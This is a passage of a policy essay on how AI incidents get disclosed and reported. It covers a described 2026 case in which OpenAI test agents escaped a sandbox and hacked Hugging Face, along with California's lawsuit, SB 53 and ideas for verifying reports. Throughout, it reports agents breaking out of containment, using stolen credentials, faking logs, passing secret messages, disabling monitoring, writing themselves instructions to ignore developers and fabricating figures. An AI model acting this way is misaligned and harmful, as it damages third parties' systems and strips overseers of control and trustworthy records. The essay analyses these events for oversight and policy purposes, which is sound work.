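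For the July test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure how well they could do it. According to KQED, the agents found an unknown flaw in the one service that linked the sandbox to the outside and used it to reach a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

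Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on July 16. It suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI also said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but it is unclear when that contact began. California's AI law did not require a report because the attack injured nobody and happened during a safety test.

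The day before that announcement, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. No outsider is known to have forced this disclosure, but Hugging Face had gone public four days earlier, so OpenAI may already have expected questions.

The "wiki incident" took longer to come out. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had turned a dormant German wiki into a message board where they traded tips for cheating on OpenAI's tests. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and had kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI said it had handled Hugging Face as a security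 incident, with consequences for another company, and the wiki as a research finding. Treating misbehavior as a research finding is reasonable when it happens inside a laboratory, but less so when agents have taken over someone else's website.

Other researchers soon found more incidents. A second report by Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits that agents made between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages they left on text-sharing sites while working on a problem about cancer statistics in Iowa. One researcher also linked agents to tens of thousands of requests for a single page on Vanderbilt University's website, which left a user's access key in a publicly readable log. It is unclear how much of this OpenAI already knew. The researchers did not need a subpoena to find this activity because its traces were public.

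The Australian case is harder to date. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the breach involved a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

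A company can be slow to discover an incident or slow to disclose it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident within days of learning what its agents had done, so its main failure there was late discovery. It was slow to disclose the wiki incident. The Australian delay could be either, because OpenAI may not have noticed the breach until late summer. A penalty for late disclosure would have put pressure on OpenAI to report the wiki incident sooner, but it could not have made the company report an attack it had not noticed. That would have required better monitoring. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

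### The framework of September 16

Amid reports about the wiki, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework and six previously undisclosed incidents.

OpenAI's framework covers incidents from development to public use, including unauthorised actions by models, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems. AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) reports that an incident can qualify even if it harmed nobody and was not part of a pattern. This threshold is much lower than in most reporting laws and closer to the one for pilots' reports to NASA.

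Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected incident. The company's safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the incident needs no investigation, and within twelve if it needs a minor one. Larger investigations take longer, and OpenAI expects to use them mainly for complex cases involving third parties. It may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but security and legal obligations can delay the details.

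The attack on Hugging Face, the wiki takeover and the Australian breach all involved third parties. If the framework had existed in the spring, all three might well have been placed on the slowest track, where neither target applies. The deadlines are strictest for incidents that stayed inside the company, which outsiders are least able to discover and therefore to check.

Only OpenAI employees decide which incidents to publish. An employee whom the reviewers overrule can appeal to senior leadership, but Reuters had just reported that senior leaders kept the wiki incident hidden. No outside body sees the incidents that reviewers decide not to publish. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

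Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web pointed out, however, that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

The six incidents had minor effects, but they revealed important things about the models. In one, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers and slipped them into 27 summaries of its own work. In another, a model searched GitHub for other people's leaked access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and then made up company earnings figures it had failed to find. The public learned of the oldest incident, from October 2025, 11 months after it happened.

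OpenAI kept publishing cases that autumn, and by October 16 the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June, according to a Fortune report that month. In October it also disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. The framework can only speed up the disclosure of incidents that someone at OpenAI has noticed, and an agent that disables monitoring may leave employees with nothing to flag.

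Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express. Reuters found that AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as having disclosed such failures, but it warned that Meta, Google DeepMind and others might have had some too, and Meta reported one within two months.

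### What officials did next

A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation. He said that month that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

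California sued on November 16. Its complaint claims that OpenAI violated a law against unfair competition by misleading the public with promises of strict control and constant oversight of its tests. It also claims that the tests created a public nuisance by putting other people's computers at risk. The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI develops and tests models, any profits the company made from the alleged misconduct, and a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

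The suit names two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every misled customer instead, they could be far larger. The order to change its testing could cost the company more than either amount, since it might slow the development of new models.

In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. No court has ruled on these allegations.

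According to the Associated Press, OpenAI replied that California seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found in their own models. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created the disclosure framework. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also notified the affected organisations. Pusateri added that the company would continue to share information with the attorney general.

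The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other subjects.

OpenAI itself reported the wiki incident to the European Commission. The Commission confirmed this on September 7 but did not say when it had received the report or under which legal provision. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the takeover of a dormant wiki does not obviously meet the legal definition of a serious incident. If that is right, OpenAI told a regulator more than it had to, though it did so either shortly before or after its earlier silence about the wiki became a public embarrassment. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned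 to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

### More than 80 incidents, or 19?

According to California's complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, but subtracting one figure from the other does not show that it left at least 60 unpublished.

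The complaint's introduction does not define losing control, and the state's descriptions of the incidents vary. Bonta's statement called the attack on Hugging Face one of "80 known incidents", while his office described it as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard. The term "cyber incident" suggests an attack on somebody's computers, but an agent could escape from a sandbox without attacking anyone. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed attacks.

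OpenAI's 19 cases are examples of misbehaviour that the company chose to publish. Some involved no escape, such as those in which models tried to hide their mistakes during training. A single case can cover several events. The uploads of October and January count as one of the six cases from September, and the 27 altered summaries also count as one case.

If each published case covered about four losses of control, the 19 would account for 76, and the two figures would describe nearly the same events. If only five of the 19 involved a loss of control, and each covered one event, more than 75 would remain unpublished. NPR reports that the larger number exceeds both what OpenAI had disclosed publicly and what outside researchers had found, so some events probably remain unpublished, though how many is unknown.

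It is also unclear whether OpenAI was compelled to give the larger figure. The complaint mentions the admission just before it describes OpenAI's poor response to the subpoenas, but does not connect the two. OpenAI may have given the number in answer to a subpoena, or in one of the conversations it describes as constructive engagement. Either way, it gave the number to an official with the power to demand it, and had not given it to the public. This is modest evidence that legal powers led to a disclosure that the voluntary framework had not. Those powers also have limits, since Bonta's office says it still lacks answers to its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

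### Did exposure produce the disclosures?

The order of events suggests that it often did. OpenAI explained its part in the July attack after the victim had announced it, and discussed the wiki after Reuters had asked about it. It promised a framework while journalists and researchers were finding its agents on one website after another. On this reading, victims, reporters and officials made detection more likely, as foreign banks did for the Swiss tax authorities, and a company that expected others to expose it preferred to give its own account.

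This would also explain why OpenAI published so many old incidents at once. If 12 websites have found evidence of activity by a company's agents, another probably will too, and the scandal will be smaller if the company has already disclosed the incident.

The risk of exposure does not explain every disclosure, however. Three of the six incidents from September happened inside OpenAI's systems: the self-written instructions, the concealed mistakes, and a message board that agents had set up in an internal software store. Outsiders had almost no chance of learning about these unless an employee told them. OpenAI may have published them to inform the debate about regulation, as Chen said, or because it thinks other developers can learn from them.

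Such disclosures also do OpenAI little harm. None of the six had significant consequences, so the company could earn a reputation for candour, much as American factories could by reporting missing forms to the EPA. But the October disclosure about disabled monitoring was damaging enough for California to use it in its lawsuit.

Outside observers disagree about how much credit OpenAI deserves. An expert interviewed by Scientific American thought that some companies might not have been as forthcoming. But David Krueger, the founder of a group that campaigns against the race to build advanced AI, said "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," according to Common Dreams.

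### Will the lawsuit teach others to stay silent?

California built its case partly from OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites the October disclosure and a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that anything the company publishes about its failures may later appear in a complaint. The reported European investigations support the same conclusion, since they target two companies that made disclosures.

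Suppose a developer has had an incident that would do it 100 units of harm if outsiders exposed it, and the chance of exposure is 20 percent. The expected harm from staying silent is 20 units. If disclosing would cause only 10 units of harm, through embarrassment, the developer discloses. But if the lawsuit convinces the developer that disclosing also carries a 15 percent chance of penalties worth 100 units, the expected harm from disclosing rises to 25 units, and the developer stays silent.

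But the lawsuit could also make silence more expensive. If courts add a penalty of 50 for concealing an incident that later comes to light, the expected cost of silence rises to 20 percent of 150, or 30, and disclosure is again cheaper. Whether other companies disclose therefore depends largely on what they think California is punishing. The complaint accuses OpenAI of running unsafe tests, making misleading promises and withholding details, not of publishing the incidents. A company with good safeguards that disclosed everything would face a much weaker case, although one that published nothing may have attracted no attention at all.

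California had never offered OpenAI leniency, so it did not break a promise by suing. According to Hennis, the European code describes reporting as "not an admission of wrongdoing". That wording may make a report easier to file, but it does not stop regulators from investigating the incident. American pilots have much better protection because the FAA generally cannot use their reports to NASA against them. Extending such a rule to AI companies would remove much of their reason to stay silent, but it would also have kept California from relying on OpenAI's disclosures about tests that put other people's computers at risk.

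Both readings could be true, since exposure could have produced the disclosures of 2026 and the lawsuit could still discourage disclosures in 2027. But they lead to different predictions about incidents that stay inside a company. If exposure drives disclosure, developers should disclose incidents that leave traces outside the company, and do so faster when more researchers are looking. The lawsuit should have little effect on the disclosure of incidents that outsiders could not find, because companies would rarely have disclosed those anyway. If punishment discourages candour, companies should disclose fewer purely internal incidents after November 16, while still acknowledging attacks that victims have already noticed.

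OpenAI's behaviour before the lawsuit is only slight evidence against the second reading. It disclosed four more cases in October, after California served its subpoena. But it was probably still working through a backlog from the spring, and an investigation gives a company a reason to quickly publish anything officials may soon discover.

By December 5 it was too early to judge the lawsuit's effect. An incident that staff classified on November 16 as needing a minor investigation would not have been due for publication until around December 3. Even later, changes in the total number of disclosures will be hard to interpret, because better sandboxes would reduce the number of incidents, more capable agents might increase it, and a fall in disclosures could also mean that companies had become more secretive.

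OpenAI's internal records would be better evidence of what prompted the disclosures. If staff had drafted a public account of the wiki incident before Reuters called, exposure mattered less than it seems, but if nobody planned to publish one, it probably mattered a great deal. The lawsuit may make these records public. To gauge the lawsuit's effect on other companies, one could compare Anthropic, which Bonta has said he is examining, with a developer such as Moonshot AI that has less to fear from an American court. Even a clear difference would be only suggestive, because the sample is small and Moonshot also faces different pressures at home.

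## AI incident reporting laws and the capacity to check reports

California already had a law on reporting AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. Unlike OpenAI's own framework, SB 53 makes disclosure a legal duty. But the state can punish a company that ignores this duty only after learning of the incident from someone else.

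### What California requires

SB 53 covers frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models with more computing power than a fixed threshold. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
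- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as expert-level help from a model with biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

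Developers must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The first report to Cal OES can be short, and the developer can amend it later. Members of the public can report through the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the agency has to review only the developers' reports.

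The reports are exempt from public records requests. Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary that leaves out the companies' names.

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law sets no fine if they don't. The law has no safe harbour, so the attorney general could use a report against the company that filed it.

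Late amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California Legislature analysis.

### An attack below the threshold

At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was not catastrophic, which rules out the first three kinds of incident.

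The fourth kind is harder to judge. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 exempts deception only in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. But OpenAI would have had to report the deception only if the agents were trying to subvert its controls and the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Snow's reading is reasonable, though another official could have disagreed. A developer making this judgement about its own model has an obvious reason to prefer the reading that requires no report.

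Companies in other industries have exploited vague thresholds. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. It describes how American carmakers, facing unclear rules on which safety documents they had to hand over, gave confusing answers and denied that defects were related to safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied.

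State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener was running for Congress when he made this claim, so he had an interest in defending the earlier bill, but it would at least have required yearly outside audits of OpenAI's safety practices.

### Duties elsewhere, and voluntary channels

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Wei and Heim call the definition somewhat ambiguous and note that most reporting systems do not try to cover both safety failures and rights violations.

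Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August report in The Next Web. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts research and so would not cover tests like the one in July.

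SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

No federal law requires such reports. The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House on July 23, would require incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Two lawyers still described it as a proposal in mid-September (Benedetto and Lewis 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). It will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January.

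A narrower House bill would have come closer to covering the July attack. It would require developers to tell the Department of Commerce within seven days about models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if no one was harmed, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

Senators have discussed a measure that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers are taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The measure would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. If a federal law replaced SB 53 but the Commerce Department lacked the staff to enforce it, the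 country could have less oversight than before.

Other channels are voluntary. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold but does not require them to. Six AI and chip companies signed a nonbinding "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on September 29, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Volunteers also run public databases of AI failures. The largest rely on media reports (Dixon and Frase 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*), so they rarely reveal an incident that journalists have not already found.

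### Who would check the reports?

In California, Cal OES receives the reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer's systems or demand its records. The attorney general can issue subpoenas and sue, but needs some reason to suspect a company.

| Body | Can it demand more than the developer offers? | What is publicly known about incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Not under SB 53 | First yearly summary due January 1, 2027 |
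| California attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Developers send their reports to Cal OES |
| European Commission | Yes, and it can evaluate models | OpenAI reported the wiki incident |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | No, it relies on voluntary agreements | Developers have no legal duty to report to it |

The proposed 2026–27 budget gives Cal OES $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Budget Committee. Those totals also cover earthquake preparation, federal grant distribution and public safety communications, so they are a poor guide to how many people could assess a report of a deceptive AI model. The agency has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report while at Oxford.

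The state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, asked for $4.3 million in one-time and ongoing funding for its SB 53 duties, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. About $250,000 a year would pay for consultants. A few million dollars could cover a small team to read reports and pursue an occasional case, but probably not regular inspections of several of the world's most valuable companies.

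The federal government's AI specialists work mainly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, says officials fired a new CAISI director within days of hiring him. The other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not communicate with other agencies. Ball now works at OpenAI, which would prefer CAISI to evaluate models without being able to block them. But his complaint that the government lacks technical experts would apply equally to an agency that read incident reports.

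Higher budgets would not solve this quickly, because public agencies compete for experts with the companies they oversee. One contributor to the Carnegie report, for example, has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, one of its advisers, joined OpenAI. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector.

The number of reports Cal OES has received is not public. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A total of zero in the January summary could mean that no incident met the high threshold, that developers failed to notice incidents that did, or that they noticed them but did not report them.

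### When only the developer knows

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If none of these turns up an incident, the developer's legal duty to report it is in practice voluntary.

Suppose filing a report would cost a developer $5 million because it would have to postpone a new model. California can fine the developer at most $1 million for one missing report, so the fine alone would not make reporting worthwhile even if detection were certain. The European limit for a developer with $10 billion in turnover is $300 million, so the expected fine could exceed the cost of reporting once the chance of detection is above about 1.7 percent, though a fine of any size would have no effect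 if that chance were zero.

Companies have reasons to report incidents besides the fine for failing to do so. Lying about catastrophic risk is a separate violation of SB 53, and a cover-up could damage a company more than either penalty. Confidentiality also makes a report to Cal OES less damaging than a public announcement. Many executives would obey the law anyway. But these reasons are weakest where the law is most needed, at a company that has something serious to hide and expects nobody to find out.

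Some evidence suggests that reporting duties can change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Identity theft complaints fell by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there failed to report breaches in which the thieves also took the key. After states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. However, a company that hides a breach risks discovery because stolen data often leads to fraud that customers notice, whereas an AI agent that deceives its developer inside a closed test leaves no such victims.

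SB 53's 15-day reporting period also begins only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report than one that monitors them well. In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to breach other organisations' security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would address OpenAI's main failure in July, but the state would still need a way to check that the monitoring worked.

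### Who else could find out

Victims, such as Hugging Face in July, are the most independent source because they don't need the developer's permission to report an incident. But they see only what happens to them, and they may not know that the intruder was an AI agent or whose it was. The owner of a dormant website may not notice the intrusion. A developer can also try to pay a victim to stay silent. Wei and Heim point out that manufacturers of defective products have used confidential settlements to keep the defects from the public.

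Employees can see incidents that people outside the company don't. SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing staff who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

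These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although others keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. Contractors were dropped from the bill, and disclosures to journalists are not protected. Because the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, an employee who knew about it could not have qualified for protection just by showing that the company had failed to report it. The employee would have needed to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken another part of the law or created a catastrophic danger.

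The law also offers no reward for reporting incidents, unlike cartel law, under which an executive who reports a cartel may escape prison. An AI employee who reports an incident may lose friends, a career and valuable shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, publicly warned about the danger of AI, but Reuters' account of his warning concerns what people at the companies believe rather than a particular hidden incident. Staff willing to criticise their industry may still be reluctant to reveal their employer's secrets.

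### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can look for incidents that no victim has noticed and no employee has reported. According to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such an arrangement in September. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

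OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The agreed scope of an investigation can matter more than the right to publish. In August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported on the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI let them investigate. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the inquiry to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem, so the public learned a lot about the agents but much less about the company.

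Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with its own legal powers, METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent. An evaluator who expects the company to renew the arrangement may hesitate to publish something damaging. But a company that ended the arrangement soon after a dispute would attract suspicion, which gives evaluators some leverage. Six people with broad access are probably more likely to find a hidden incident than a state office that waits for reports, but they cannot read everything thousands of agents do.

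A legal duty to report could make evaluators less dependent on the company's goodwill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would require registered evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about imminent risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The developer could then no longer decide whether the government heard about those risks. But the duty would cover only imminent risks, so a past escape that did little damage might not qualify. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting.

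The FRONTIER Act would instead license competing organisations to verify developers' safety. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which promotes this model, argues that competition would improve testing methods and that the government could revoke the licences of unreliable verifiers. But if developers chose their own verifiers, they might prefer the most lenient ones. The threat of revocation would help only if the government could find out what a careless verifier had missed, which again depends on the government's own capacity to check.

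California took a smaller step in September with two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors must register from 2029, keep their reports for at least ten years and avoid conflicts of interest. The laws do not require developers to hire an auditor. Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to speed up parts of the work and raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier companies.

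### Logs that the agents cannot edit

Accident investigators rely on flight recorders because they provide data even when the crew cannot explain what happened. Dixon and Frase suggest exploring automatic data collection for AI incidents too. Developers could record every command an agent runs, every website it contacts and every change to its monitoring, and let an auditor examine a random sample of the records.

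This would give the state a chance of detecting hidden incidents that did not depend on anyone having the courage to come forward. Suppose auditors examine one test in ten and recognise a serious incident in half the logs that contain one. A hidden incident then has a 5 percent chance of discovery. In the earlier example, where reporting costs $5 million, any penalty above $100 million would make reporting the cheaper choice. A $1 million penalty would be too small even if auditors found every hidden incident.

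Logs can also be incomplete or false. The agents in the July attack faked parts of their logs, so a useful logging system would have to store records where the agents could not reach them. The developer usually decides what to record and how long to keep it, and could withhold sensitive parts as trade secrets. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish for five years, but it does not require them to keep logs of what their agents do.

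### Should one office both learn and punish?

Wei and Heim argue that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine will not describe their mistakes freely. Governments may therefore need separate systems, as in aviation, where NASA receives the reports. A regulator may also discourage reports that make it look bad, and an agency with no enforcement role has less reason to do so.

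Attempts to copy the aviation scheme have had mixed success. NASA also runs a confidential reporting scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined it by 2022. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join such a scheme, since they compete fiercely and already share little about their models. Unions also help run some of the other aviation schemes, and the AI industry has almost none.

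Anonymity would also be harder to provide. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies could have written a report about an unreleased model that found an unknown flaw in a test of hacking skills, and competitors might guess which one. The learning agency could also discover a serious danger that it had no power to stop and had promised not to pass on. An exception for imminent danger would address this, but it would reduce trust in the agency somewhat.

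Separate reporting systems also create more paperwork. In the United States, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of which overlap. A separate scheme for learning from AI incidents makes the most sense for events that harmed nobody, because other developers can learn a lot from them and there is little for the state to punish.

### Sorting the reports

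Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, propose combining mandatory reports of the most important incidents with voluntary reports of other incidents and reports from the public. They want an independent agency to investigate the most significant incidents. Wei and Heim also see a role for voluntary reports of incidents below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

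As evidence for mandatory reporting, Dixon and Frase compare two systems that collected reports from New York hospitals. The state's mandatory system received 11,028 reports between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state over a similar period. The totals are not directly comparable because the voluntary system collected only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. But the gap is so large that the legal duty probably explains part of it. Hospitals in the 2018 sample still failed to report most of the events they had to report, so a duty can greatly increase reporting and still leave many incidents unreported.

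Their example from road safety has a similar weakness. Federal regulators investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After they ordered companies to report such crashes, they recorded 522 in under two years. But this compares investigations with reports, and more cars had the technology by then. Crashes also leave wreckage, injured people and police records, which make it risky for a carmaker to hide one.

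Lowering the threshold would bring in incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but also many trivial ones. Wei and Heim cite a health care estimate that near misses may be 300 times as common as events that cause harm. If AI developers had ten harmful incidents a year and the same ratio applied, officials would receive 3,000 reports of near misses. Reading them at half a day each would occupy about seven full-time specialists, not counting any investigation. Those specialists could not spend that time looking for unreported incidents.

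A vague reporting threshold saves no work, because cautious companies would report almost everything and others would report almost nothing. Regulators could save work by requiring a short notice for a few clear events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or disabling its monitoring, and asking for details only when the event looked serious. Developers could send less important failures to a voluntary scheme in batches. Officials would have to check some of the short notices at random, because a company could otherwise make a serious incident look routine.

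The investigation agency that Dixon and Frase propose would help with incidents that someone has already reported. It is modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the causes of aircraft crashes and rarely has to discover that a crash has happened. An AI agency that could investigate only after a report would not learn about incidents that developers concealed.

Ziosi describes SB 53 as an attempt to "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check their claims. The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Letting companies design their own practices suits a technology that changes faster than legislators can rewrite the rules. But so far the law relies on companies'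 disclosures, and California has yet to build most of the capacity to check them. If the early evidence comes mainly from companies' own reports, and the companies with the worst incidents disclose the least, officials may wrongly conclude that the risks are small.

### What a safe harbour would give up

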